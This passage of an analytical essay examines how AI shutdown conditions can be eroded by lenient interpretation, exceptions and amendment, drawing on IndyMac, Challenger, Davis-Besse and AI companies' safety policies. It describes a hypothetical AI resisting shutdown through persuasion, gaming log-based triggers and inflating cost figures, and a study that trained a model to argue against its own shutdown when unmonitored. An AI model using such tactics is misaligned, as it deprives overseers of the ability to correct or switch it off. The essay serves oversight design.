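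The Treasury OIG's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) describes what happened next. In the spring of 2008 the accounting firm Ernst & Young reviewed IndyMac's figures for the quarter ending on 31 March and proposed corrections that would have taken the ratio below 10 per cent. On 9 May IndyMac's chief executive held a conference call with a partner at Ernst & Young and a regional director of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the bank's regulator. The chief executive asked whether IndyMac could record a payment that its parent company was making in May as if it had arrived by 31 March. The director agreed. The parent paid in $50 million that day, and IndyMac counted $18 million of it towards the earlier quarter, the amount it needed to keep the ratio above 10 per cent.

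The director had obtained no documents to support this. In September a more senior OTS official told the auditors that the parent had reportedly made a formal promise of the $18 million by 31 March, but in October the official reported that no such promise existed. Ernst & Young's staff had never seen a backdated payment and accepted this one only because the regulator had. The FDIC was also misinformed. According to its spokesman in ProPublica's *IndyMac Exposes Rift Between Regulators*, OTS notified the FDIC on 10 May of an $18 million promise that could count towards the first quarter, and the FDIC discovered the truth only after the bank had closed. Ernst & Young and the FDIC could each have caught the mistake, but both relied on the regulator's word.

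The director decided only which date a sum of money belonged to, and on that reading IndyMac had not crossed the 10 per cent line. Nobody lowered the line or granted a waiver. (The safety officer could do much the same by dating a concealment to the day it happened instead of the day reviewers confirmed it, so that it falls outside the 30 days.) In its quarterly filing, IndyMac reported a ratio of 10.26 per cent but disclosed that it would have been 9.27 per cent if the bank had applied April's credit-rating downgrades. The Treasury OIG concluded that OTS could have reclassified the bank in May on that ground alone. OTS waited until 1 July and closed IndyMac ten days later, at an estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund of $10.7 billion.

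The auditors attributed this loss mainly to reckless lending. The backdating did not cause it, but delayed the restrictions by about seven weeks at a bank that was already failing. The auditors also found that the treatment broke accepted accounting principles, so this was not a hard case at the edge of a word's meaning. If nobody checks, an interpreter can misapply a rule well outside the doubtful cases that Hart described. Here the backdating took one request on one call from the party that stood to gain, with no AI system involved.

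IndyMac was one of six savings banks that the Treasury OIG found to have backdated capital. At one of the others, a senior OTS official at headquarters ordered the backdating. A regional official recalled that headquarters had already heard that the paperwork was missing. At another, OTS staff objected, but the bank went ahead and OTS let the figures stand. OTS made only one of the six correct its accounts. In January 2009, six months after IndyMac had closed, OTS issued good, precise guidance. Under it, a parent company's promise of capital counts only if the parent has signed it before the quarter ends and paid before the bank issues its accounts.

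### Who interprets today

Like the frameworks of other leading developers, Anthropic's policy contains no shutdown condition, but it is unusually clear about who interprets it. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls on interpreting and applying the policy. The same officer proposes updates to it and approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. Someone who persuaded this officer could therefore influence the policy's interpretation, its amendment, and the development and deployment decisions that depend on it.

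Combining the jobs makes some sense, because the person who applies a policy every day is the first to see where it fails. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy together, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. Staff can report suspected breaches to an executive who does not answer to the officer, or to a board member if the officer's own conduct is in question. About once a year an outside party checks whether the company has followed its procedures, but not whether the officer's judgments were right.

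The thresholds also depend on the company's judgment. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as met "if we determine" that its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or that AI progress has sped up dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. It has reworded this threshold more than once since February and admits that it is hard to pin down. Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model it has judged to be past the threshold and the public version leaves out a good deal. A finding that a model has not reached the threshold therefore does not require outside review, although the trust may still ask for one.

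*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes an incentive that complicates this arrangement. Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have obliged it to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to pause. This was part of Anthropic's own case for rewriting the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that risk assessment at the company felt "subject to distortive pressure". None of this is evidence that Anthropic ever misjudged a model. Williams and Freund came to view the rewrite more favourably, because they prefer an honest statement of limits to commitments that a company will not keep. But they add that Anthropic is still in effect "grading its own homework", since it sets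 its own goals and judges its own progress.

Switching off a product that earns money would usually cost a company more than adding safeguards to it, so the company should have a stronger incentive to conclude that a shutdown condition has not been met. A persuasive system would then only have to give reasons to people who already hoped to reach that conclusion. One remedy is to require a smaller first step. If a company only had to stop the hospital system for two days while outsiders looked at the logs, it would find it easier to admit to a third case, though a two-day stop protects patients less than an open-ended shutdown does.

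### Making interpretation harder to influence

The most obvious defence is a mechanical trigger, which a program measures without anyone's judgment, such as the number of times the system alters a log that it has no permission to change. This leaves the officer little to reinterpret. But the measurement may stop reflecting what it is meant to measure. Karnofsky warns that people who find a requirement unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter but not its spirit, and a reviewed system could do the same. If the program counted missing log entries, for example, the system could log every error in a form that no operator would read. The tests may also go out of date, which is why Anthropic gave them up. IndyMac's ratio was about as mechanical as a trigger can be, yet the result depended on a human judgment about a date.

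Another defence is to choose interpreters who receive nothing from the system under review, including messages, summaries and any analysis it helped to write. Anthropic's conditions for outside reviewers are a useful start. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must have no family or romantic ties to Anthropic's staff. The organisation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income. These conditions deal with money and personal ties, so a company that feared persuasion by the system would have to require independence from the system itself. It would also have to check the reviewers' other software, since their AI assistant might run on the same underlying model.

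Isolated interpreters know less. They could not ask the hospital system why it left an entry out, so they would miss a truthful explanation as well as a misleading one. To avoid some of this loss, software outside the system's control could copy the raw logs, and an intermediary could put a fixed list of written questions to the system and pass on only the answers that reviewers can check against other records. But isolation does not help if the interpreters defer to somebody who is not isolated. Ernst & Young was independent of IndyMac's regulator but still took the regulator's word.

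The third defence changes the burden of proof, so that doubt counts as "met". Suppose the officer thinks that the trigger has occurred with probability *q*. Let *F* be the harm of a needless shutdown and *M* the harm of leaving on a system that should be off. Switching off does less expected harm when *qM* > (1 − *q*)*F*, which is the same as

*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If *M* is nine times *F*, the officer should switch the system off whenever *q* is above 0.1. An officer who starts with *q* at 0.6 and uses the ordinary test of "more likely than not" will leave the system on if *q* drops to 0.49. Under the stricter test, the system has to persuade the officer to lower *q* below 0.1, so it gains little by making the evidence less clear and has to make a convincing case that nothing happened. Under that test, the IndyMac director, who had no document showing that the money was there in March,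 would have had to treat the bank as below the capital threshold.

Anthropic applied a default of this sort in May 2025, when it switched on stronger safeguards against misuse of its models because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky writes of a potentially vast "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic could tolerate that uncertainty because its models stayed in service with the safeguards on. A hospital that had to keep its scheduling system off until someone resolved the doubt might have to go without it for just as long.

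False alarms are the other cost, and a rule that counts doubtful cases can produce a surprising number of them. Suppose that an honest hospital system leaves, on average, λ log entries every 30 days that reviewers cannot tell from concealment, that these entries turn up at random, and that each one counts as a case. The chance of three or more in a given 30 days is

1 − e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2).

In an invented example, a log has one ambiguous entry a month on average, and the chance of a needless shutdown is about 8 per cent a month. Over a year, the chance of at least one needless shutdown is about 63 per cent. If better record-keeping halves the number of ambiguous entries, the yearly figure falls to about 16 per cent. This suggests that a company that wants doubt to count as "met" should first spend money on its logs. Otherwise the officer is likely to switch off a system that was working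 properly, and will be readier to grant an exception the next time.

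## Exceptions: leaving the rule in place but not applying it this time

If reviewers confirm a third case against the hospital system on a Monday, an officer who grants an exception agrees that the rule requires a shutdown but leaves the system on until Friday. The exception leaves a record that the trigger occurred, which a lenient interpretation would not, and it keeps the rule the same for later cases, which an amendment would not. Of the powers over the rules, the power to grant exceptions is probably the easiest for a persuasive system to exploit.

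### Why exceptions suit a persuader

Under the example rule the officer has 24 hours, which is little time to check a claim about next week's operations. The harm of switching the system off is easy to picture because it falls on patients named on the operating list, while leaving on a system that hides errors endangers patients whom nobody can name yet. The system also has more information about the operating list than anyone else, because it writes the list.

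An officer can grant an exception to a shutdown rule without giving up any belief. The officer can keep supporting the rule, and telling colleagues so, while the system runs, and the text of the policy stays the same. By contrast, someone who counts three cases as two must defend a strained reading, and a director who votes for a threshold of five must explain the vote.

One exception blocks only one shutdown, but that drawback disappears if the officer grants the next one too.

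### Telling a warning from an excuse

A system that wanted an exception would probably talk about practicalities rather than say that it wanted to stay on. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, deliberately built a model that does this. They were testing a way to detect behaviour that a model shows only in certain circumstances, so they needed models with such behaviour. They trained one of them, a small version of the open model Qwen3, to argue against shutting down, replacing or scaling back an AI system whenever its instructions indicated that nobody reviewed its answers.

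The researchers list the objections they had in mind: the risks of the transition, money already spent, lost institutional memory, abilities that a replacement may lack, and users who depend on the system. They also penalised milder responses. An answer that proposed running the old and new systems side by side for a while, or returning to the question next quarter, scored 75 out of 100 for shutdown avoidance.

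An honest adviser might say any of these things. Kane and colleagues could call them attempts to avoid shutdown because they had trained the model to avoid it, but an officer has only the words to judge by. The study also doesn't show that commercial systems argue this way on their own.

Money already spent is gone whether or not the system stays on, so it is never a reason to keep the system running. The other objections may well be true, but they would be true of almost any AI system that people had found useful, and therefore of almost any shutdown. The drafters of a shutdown condition knew this and adopted the rule anyway, so in Raz's terms the rule excludes these reasons. An officer can therefore ask whether an objection would apply equally well on any other day. The objection that staff are out of practice at making the rota by hand would apply on any day, but the objection that a train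 has crashed and forty casualties are on their way would not.

Checking the figures also helps, as one of the study's training examples shows. A vice-president at a health software firm with six months' money left wants to announce the end of an AI documentation tool that costs $95,000 a year. The answer the model learned to imitate rewrites the announcement to postpone the decision. According to the new version, engineers without the tool would spend 8 to 12 hours a week on documentation, at a cost of $3,200 to $4,800 a week, or about $180,000 a year. The vice-president supplied none of these figures, and they put an engineer's time at $400 an hour. At $150 an hour, the work would cost between about $62,000 and $94,000 a year, and dropping the tool would still save money.

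An officer with a 24-hour deadline cannot verify every claim, since AI persuaders like those that Hackenburg and colleagues tested make dozens in a conversation. It makes more sense to find the one claim the exception depends on and have someone the system cannot reach verify it.

The good answer in the same training example also admits that code reviews will take longer without the tool. Unlike the bad one, it then sets a date for updating the checklists so that the cut can go ahead. Officers could similarly ask the system what must happen for the shutdown to take place on time. A genuine warning can usually be turned into a task, such as printing Thursday's operating list or phoning the blood bank. A devious system could list tasks that would take six weeks, so somebody who knows the hospital has to judge the list.

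Questioning the system about its motives is unlikely to help. Kane and colleagues tried ten ways of getting their trained models to reveal their habits, 100 times each, and could not tell them from control models that had learned to behave well. They could tell them apart by retraining both on blatant examples of the behaviour while letting only a small share of their parameters change, commonly 3 to 10 per cent, because the model with the hidden habit learned the behaviour faster. The test requires time and access to the model's parameters, and the researchers have not established how often it raises false alarms. A company could run it before a system goes into a hospital, but hardly on the Monday night when the officer has to decide.

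### The launch constraint on the space shuttle

The best-known case of an exception that became a habit comes from the space shuttle program and did not involve persuasion by an AI system. Rubber O-rings were meant to keep hot gas from leaking through the joints of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. On 25 June 1985, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer, Thiokol, took apart a nozzle joint from a flight launched in April and found that the first of its two rings had never sealed. Erosion had removed 0.171 inches of that ring, though the engineers' model allowed for at most 0.090, and the gas had started to erode the second ring.

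According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at NASA's Marshall centre, and the centre's problem assessment committee then placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle. Under Marshall's written definition, such a constraint held until engineers had resolved the problem or had good enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight.

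The constraint was a rule against flying with an unsolved problem, but Mulloy waived it for every flight after 10 July 1985. Challenger's last flight was the seventh in a row to receive a waiver. When the commission's chairman asked what a constraint meant, Mulloy answered that it meant presenting data, at the review before each flight, on whether the latest damage was still within past experience. In practice, the rule had come to require only a presentation about the problem.

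Mulloy had a technical reason for the waivers. NASA now tested the nozzle joints at a pressure of 200 pounds per square inch, and Mulloy reasoned that a ring that passed this test could seal. But the test could blow holes in the putty inside the joint, and Mulloy agreed that such holes were the main cause of the erosion. The commission found that the share of flights with damaged nozzle joints had risen from 12 to 56 per cent when NASA raised the test pressure to 100 pounds, and to 88 per cent at 200.

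Managers higher up might have objected if they had known. NASA required its centres to report launch constraints to the next level up, but the Presidential Commission found that neither Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, nor Jesse Moore, who was responsible for the final readiness review, knew of the constraint or the six earlier waivers.

Challenger broke apart within 73 seconds of lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, as *The Challenger Accident* recounts. The failed joint was a field joint, which connects two sections of a booster, and the constraint covered only nozzle joints, so the seventh waiver did not by itself cause the accident. But enforcing the constraint would have kept the shuttle on the ground while engineers studied its seals. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, also suggested to Mulloy that when the analysis of erosion failed for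 the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joint became suspect.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, looked for broken rules as proof of misconduct at NASA. The supposed violations she studied closely turned out to be "completely in accordance with NASA rules". This should worry anyone drafting an exception clause, because although Marshall did fail to report the constraint upwards, Mulloy had the authority to grant the waivers, and nothing limited how many.

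### The Davis-Besse reactor

An outside regulator decided whether the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio could delay an inspection. In 2001, cracks turned up in the vertical tubes that pass through the steel lid of the reactor vessel at a plant in South Carolina. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, asked the operators of similar plants to inspect their tubes by 31 December or justify running without an inspection. Inspecting the tubes meant shutting down, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, asked to wait until it refuelled the plant at the end of the following March.

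*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes what followed. In September the NRC's staff concluded that the plant met only one of the agency's five safety principles, and they later doubted that it met even that one. They drafted an order to shut the plant down. At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to its commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue it.

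FirstEnergy replied the next day. It offered, among other things, to run the reactor at 598 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 605, to assign an operator to start the emergency cooling in an accident, and to shut down by 16 February 2002. The NRC accepted within days. One of its officials regarded the measures as "window dressing", though the staff thought the operator would reduce the risk significantly. They learned afterwards that FirstEnergy had meant to give the job to someone who already had other duties.

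The agency estimated that seven more weeks of running would add 1 chance in 200,000 of damage to the reactor core. Under its own guidance on temporary relaxations, any increase above 1 in 2 million was unacceptable. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low because it left out corrosion.

In early March, workers repairing a cracked tube happened to find a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches in the lid, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. Corrosion had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, not designed to bear pressure, still held in the reactor's cooling water. The plant did not run again for two years.

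The NRC had issued no order, so strictly speaking it granted no exception, but it had set a date and let one plant run past it. The delay probably added little to a cavity that had been growing for years, and FirstEnergy did shut the plant down six weeks earlier than it had wanted. GAO criticised the procedure more than the outcome. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so it used its guidance on licence changes, but did not always follow it. It believed it needed direct proof of a leak, which it could get only by shutting the plant down. The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy money. The NRC disputed this, and GAO could not settle the matter because officials had kept no record of the meeting at which they made the decision.

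A safety officer who asks a reviewed system what would make an exception acceptable is in the same position as the NRC was with Davis-Besse that November. The system will propose conditions by the next day. At Marshall, the pressure test that justified the waivers was contributing to the damage, and at Davis-Besse the dedicated operator did not exist. Conditions make an exception easier to grant, so the officer should check that they work before relying on them.

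### The nuclear regulator's procedure for exceptions

The NRC also has a formal procedure for exceptions, which deals with a narrower problem. A reactor's licence may require it to shut down when, say, a pump has been out of service for a set time. Sometimes this brings no safety benefit, because shutting down has its own risks and the company could repair the pump within a day. The NRC can then issue a "notice of enforcement discretion", a promise not to enforce one licence condition for a short time. It defends the practice by arguing that nobody can anticipate everything that might happen at a plant, which is Hart's point about lawmakers.

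The staff manual, NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), lets a company ask for a notice only if the problem was unexpected and there is no time to change the licence. The company may not ask for one to carry out planned maintenance or to run the plant beyond a safety limit, or after it has already broken the condition. It also cannot get a notice if the NRC has refused on technical grounds to change the licence over the same issue.

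The burden of proof is on the company, which must explain the cause, describe what it will do to offset the risk, and show that the added chance of core damage is no more than minimal, with 1 in 2 million as a guide. The estimate for Davis-Besse was ten times that. NRC staff assess the risk themselves and verify the company's claims as far as they can. The head of the regional office decides, but needs the agreement of the headquarters office that oversees reactors. A company that wants more than 72 hours must explain why it cannot solve the problem by changing its licence within that time, and the NRC expects requests for more than five days to be rare.

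Until the NRC decides, the company must keep obeying the licence, and if time runs out it must take whatever action the licence requires. The NRC may withdraw a notice early for any reason. It publishes its letter granting or refusing the request, and it can still penalise the company for whatever made the request necessary. In severe weather, the NRC may also consider the harm to the public from losing electricity. For it to do so, a government body or an independent one, such as a regional power authority, must have declared the emergency, and the company must give the name and telephone number of the official who declared it.

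NRC's *Information Collection* (2026) estimates that about four licence holders a year will use the procedure. That is a small number for a whole country, but a small number does not show that each decision is sound. The NRC also had written criteria at Davis-Besse, and officials set them aside when they became inconvenient.

### Escape clauses in AI company frameworks

AI companies have also written exceptions into their safety frameworks, although these concern the safeguards on powerful models, not shutdowns. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic's exception changed between two versions of its policy. Under the first, from September 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to prevent it. Under the second, Anthropic could loosen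 them if a competitor had passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic added that it would then press the US government to act.

The first version describes an emergency, while the second describes ordinary competition. A company can foresee that some rival will be less careful, so an exception for that case is closer to a second, weaker rule. Williams and Freund point out that the clause would also have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its own model added little risk, even when it added a lot. The clause, which was in a footnote, qualified Anthropic's commitment to pause development if safeguards fell short. Many readers took that commitment as binding until Anthropic dropped it in February 2026.

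OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a tighter clause. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but only after "rigorously" confirming this. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Public disclosure is valuable, since the shuttle waivers lasted as long as they did partly because senior managers had not heard of them. But OpenAI both confirms the facts and judges the risk, and the clause sets no date for restoring the stronger safeguards. Evidence about a rival's safeguards is also likely to be patchy, and if OpenAI uses its own models to collect and summarise it, those models can influence the decision.

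### A rule with no exceptions

One response is to abolish exceptions. In the earlier invented calculation, the system had a 0.26 chance of escaping shutdown through at least one channel. Removing the exception channel lowers this to 0.16. The officer can also truthfully tell the system, the ward managers and the chief executive that he or she has no power to grant an exception.

A ban on exceptions should also change how the hospital behaves beforehand. If managers know that the system will be shut down within 24 hours of a third case, whatever else is happening, they have a reason to keep staff in practice and a spare scheduling program ready. If they expect an exception, they can put this off, and each year without preparation makes the next request for an exception more reasonable. A system that made itself indispensable would need little argument to get one.

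The argument against banning exceptions is that someone may die because of the rule, and the people who wrote it could have foreseen that. Suppose a hospital must shut down its scheduling AI once three concealed errors are confirmed, and a train crash happens on the day of the third confirmation. The operating theatres need a new schedule every ten minutes, and the three errors may have been about nurses' shifts.

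It is also doubtful that the officer would obey. A decent person may decide that the third case did not quite count as a confirmation. That would be an exception in effect, but with no time limit and no record that the trigger had occurred. If the ban doubled the chance of a lenient interpretation from 0.10 to 0.20, the total would return to about 0.26 and the company would have gained nothing.

Whether to ban exceptions seems to depend on what the system does. A ban is reasonable where a shutdown mainly costs money, as with a system that writes advertisements, because no emergency would justify an exception. In a hospital, a narrow exception that people use openly is probably safer than a ban that they get around.

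### Keeping exceptions narrow

A company that allows exceptions can list the acceptable grounds in advance. "Emergency" is a poor ground because the officer decides what it means. The policy could borrow from the NRC's severe-weather rule and require the regional health authority to have declared a major incident. The hospital system cannot make that declaration, and the officer can confirm it by telephone. A list of unacceptable grounds may be even more useful. It could include the costs of switching to another system, money already spent, and the inconvenience to staff who are out of practice, so that an officer who hears these arguments can answer that the company has already considered them. No list will cover everything. A cyberattack that disables the hospital's telephones might be as serious as a train crash but not count as a major incident, and the officer would have to switch the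 system off.

An exception should also expire automatically. This is easier than with an amendment, because the original rule is still in place. Suppose the outside review takes 30 days and each exception lasts three. The system then needs ten exceptions in a row to stay on throughout. If the officer grants each request with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance of getting all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. But the shuttle waivers were not independent. Each flight that came back became a reason to approve the next waiver, so a tenth request would have been easier to grant than the first.

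A cap deals with this directly. With a limit of two three-day exceptions a year, the system can gain at most six days, however good its arguments. The drawback is that the officer would have no power to help in a third real emergency that year. Managers may also come to treat the two exceptions as an allowance to use up. The company could discourage this by having outsiders examine every exception afterwards, as the NRC examines whatever made a notice necessary. If the same ground comes up twice, then probably either the hospital has a problem it should fix or the company has a bad rule.

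It also matters who grants the exception. Mulloy had helped to impose the constraint and then waived it alone, and in the example rule one officer both interprets the rule and excuses the company from it. If a separate body granted exceptions, the system would have to persuade that body too, provided that its members do not get their facts from the officer or the system. Formal separation is not enough, though. The Presidential Commission found that NASA had an extensive safety programme with overlapping checks during the Apollo flights to the Moon, but had let it become ineffective by 1986. The NRC was entirely separate from FirstEnergy and still asked the company what would change its mind. The granting body should not ask the system or its operators that question. The operators should make one written request, with evidence, and if the body has not answered when the 24 hours run out, the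 system is switched off.

Besides setting these limits on how an officer may respond to a real emergency, the hospital can make the emergency smaller by preparing a handover. It could keep a simple scheduling program that does not depend on the reviewed system, print the next three days' operating lists every evening, and run one day a month without the system. An exception would then only have to cover the few hours it takes to switch over, and the officer would decide only when to shut the system down, not whether to. Drills cost money and will sometimes delay an operation, but if the first one, held on a quiet Sunday, shows that the hospital cannot manage for a day, its managers will have time to act. The hospital's own staff should write the plan, because a system that drafted the instructions for its own replacement could make them unworkable.

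## Amendment: changing the rule itself

Suppose reviewers have confirmed four cases against the hospital system within a month, and that evening the board votes three to two to change "three or more cases" in the rule to "five or more". The safety officer then has nothing to enforce. Nobody has stretched the meaning of a word or claimed an emergency, and the company has followed its own rules.

A board usually has a good reason to amend a rule, because drafters rarely get one right the first time. The example rule leaves open whether a software fault can "hide" an error, and directors who notice the gap ought to fill it. A system that wanted a weaker rule could therefore offer to help with revisions the board needs to make.

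### Which systems a change covers

The wording of an amendment determines whether it helps the system now under review. A threshold of five could apply to every system the company runs, or only to systems that enter service after the vote. If it applies only to later systems, the hospital system's threshold is still three, and persuading the board has not helped it.

Directors can easily test a proposal by limiting the change to later systems. The argument that three cases are too few for scheduling software in general is just as strong with that limit. If the proposal's supporters lose interest once the board excludes the present system, they were probably arguing about that system.

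The test has a drawback. People often discover that a rule is badly drafted when they first apply it, and a board that corrects the text only for future cases will then switch off a useful system under wording that all five directors now think is mistaken. A quick outside review would shorten the shutdown, but the hospital would still be without the system for some days.

An amendment limited to later systems should give a date and state that a retrained version keeps the date of the original. Otherwise, retraining the hospital system would make it unclear again which system the rule covers.

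### Renegotiation

Ulysses had his crew tie him up and told them to pull the ropes tighter if he begged them to let him go. He also stopped their ears with wax, so they could hear neither the Sirens nor his arguments. The arrangement worked because he had made it very hard to renegotiate.

The social theorist Jon Elster did much to bring this story into political thought. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) he treated constitutions as a society's way of tying itself to the mast, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he withdrew much of the comparison. Ulysses had a crew to keep him tied, but a society has no one outside it to enforce its constitution, and the people who write constitutions are often trying to bind their rivals and successors more than themselves. Both doubts apply to a company with a shutdown condition, because the board that sets the condition can also remove it, and the example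 rule binds the staff who carry out a shutdown far more tightly than it binds the directors.

Let *B* be what the directors believe the company would gain by changing the rule, and *C* the burden on them of changing it. They will keep the rule only while *B* < *C*. Under the example rule, *C* is very small because a change takes only one meeting and three votes. A persuasive system can try to raise *B* for as long as the directors will listen, describing each cancelled operation in as much detail as they like. It has much less influence over *C* if *C* consists of things like a public record, a regulator's questions, or the consent of people the system cannot reach.

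Strong language in the rule does little for *C*. Suppose the text forbids the hospital system to run "under any circumstances" after a third case. If three directors can delete those words in an evening, the rule holds only until those three vote to change it.

*C* can also be too high. If a company needed a year to correct a badly drafted trigger, it would have needless shutdowns all that time, and its officer would be tempted to reinterpret the trigger instead of waiting for the amendment. The amendment procedure should be hard enough that a week of good arguments can't change the rule, but easy enough that directors can use it when the rule is wrong.

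### The rule that protects the rule

Suppose the company adds a new clause: "The board may change the shutdown condition only by four votes out of five." Two directors can now block a weaker threshold. But the board can change the company's rules, including this clause, by simple majority unless somebody has provided otherwise.

Three directors who want to raise the threshold to five but cannot find a fourth vote can therefore delete the four-fifths clause first and then raise the threshold, both times by a vote of three to two. These votes are in order, so the two directors in the minority never had the veto they thought they had.

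Another layer would not help. The company could add that only four votes can delete the four-fifths clause, but if three votes can delete that addition, the majority simply needs three motions where it needed two. If the shutdown condition takes *h*₀ votes to change, the clause that protects it *h*₁, the clause that protects that one *h*₂, and so on, the effective bar is

min(*h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂, …).

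Each layer requires the majority to pass one more motion, but it doesn't require any more directors' votes. If the board meets monthly and publishes its minutes, each layer still gives the minority a month's warning. The layers add no protection if the chair can put every motion on the same evening's agenda.

The amendment clause must be at least as hard to change as the rule it protects. The simplest way to achieve this is to make the clause cover itself: "The board may change the shutdown condition, or this sentence, only by four votes out of five." Three members then can't weaken the clause first and change the condition afterwards. Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many large American companies, protects a company's founding document in the same way. If this document, the certificate of incorporation, requires a larger vote than the statute does, the company can change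 or repeal that requirement only by the same larger vote. The statute doesn't give ordinary board policies this protection, so it matters which document contains the shutdown condition.

Even a clause that governs its own amendment can be bypassed. The directors might keep the old policy and adopt a new one that takes precedence over it, or they might change who votes. If three of five directors can enlarge the board by simple majority, they can appoint five allies and then win by eight votes to two, which is exactly four-fifths. Drafters should look for the easiest series of lawful votes that ends with the system still running, and judge the rule by how hard that series would be to carry out.

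### Can a rule govern its own amendment?

Some legal philosophers have doubted whether a clause that covers itself makes sense at all. The Danish jurist Alf Ross set out the puzzle in a 1969 paper, *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law*. Section 88 of Denmark's constitution lays down how to amend the constitution. Parliament passes the change, a newly elected parliament passes it again without alteration, and the voters then approve it in a referendum. Suppose the Danes go through all this in order to replace section 88 itself with an easier procedure. The argument for the validity of the new section would run:

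1. The constitution can be changed only by the procedure in section 88.
2. By that procedure, the Danes have enacted that an ordinary act of parliament can change the constitution.
3. Therefore an ordinary act of parliament can change the constitution.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, although its authority depends on that premise. Ross avoided this by supposing an unwritten norm behind the text. Under this norm, people should obey the authority that section 88 sets up until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor until it names another, and so on. Amending the amendment clause is then a transfer of power, and the contradiction disappears.

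The American philosopher Peter Suber was less troubled by the contradiction. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990) he observed that legislatures do change their own amendment clauses and that courts and citizens treat the results as law. He concluded that such changes are valid because people accept them, whether or not anyone can deduce the new clause from the old one. Suber also invented Nomic, a game in which players move by changing the rules. Some of the starting rules are "immutable", and players can make one of these changeable only by a unanimous vote. The rule requiring unanimity is itself immutable, so players cannot remove it with a smaller majority. People have played under this rule, which applies to itself, for decades without running into logical problems.

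A shutdown condition is open to the kind of transfer Ross describes. Someone who persuades the hospital company's board to give a three-person operations committee the power to amend the rule gains more than someone who gets the threshold raised, because they can then ask the committee for a new threshold every month. The risk is easy to overlook because the board's vote would look like routine delegation. A careful drafter would make it as hard to change who may amend the rule as to change the threshold itself.

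Suber's account implies that a clause requiring four votes works only if people treat a three-to-two vote as void. Someone must be ready to do that when the vote is taken. The rule could name that person in advance, such as a company secretary who must refuse to record an invalid change, and instruct the safety officer to follow the old text until the secretary has certified the new one.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

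Anthropic has published a long record of amendments to its safety rules. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (Williams and Freund). The record contains no sign that an AI system persuaded anyone to make any of the later changes.

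The second version, in October 2024, kept the pause and included a shutdown condition for models already in service. If such a model crossed a capability threshold, and Anthropic could put neither the required safeguards nor adequate interim measures in place, the company would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the threshold. The new version also relaxed some testing rules. Anthropic (2026) lists where it fell short of the old version during the first year. Its latest round of tests had finished three days after a three-month deadline, and the new version allowed six months. Some tests had not been designed to show the safety margin that the old version required, and the new version dropped the fixed margin. The company argued that the short interval led to hasty testing and that nobody could yet predict such margins reliably. Both reasons are plausible, and Anthropic disclosed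 the lapses itself. But in both cases the company changed the rule to match what it had done, and an amendment made under pressure would look the same.

Small changes can matter as much as large ones. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed a footnote so that one of the company's security standards no longer had to hold against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic first applied that standard to its models the same month, so the change affected systems then under review. The company called the revision minor, saying that the dangers at issue came mostly from users who got around the safeguards and that few employees could steal a model.

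On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped both the pause commitment and the promise to withdraw a model from service. Two weeks earlier it had announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3.0. Preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than the company expected, so reaching one did not persuade anyone else to act. The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The safeguards the old policy foresaw for more capable models might also be impossible for one company alone. On this last point, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes its own highest standard for protecting a model from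 theft as "currently not possible".

The policy itself also argues that if one developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says it also considered defining the safeguards for higher levels so loosely that it could easily meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. The company deserves credit for that, since a loose definition would have kept the promise on paper but removed its force, with far less publicity.

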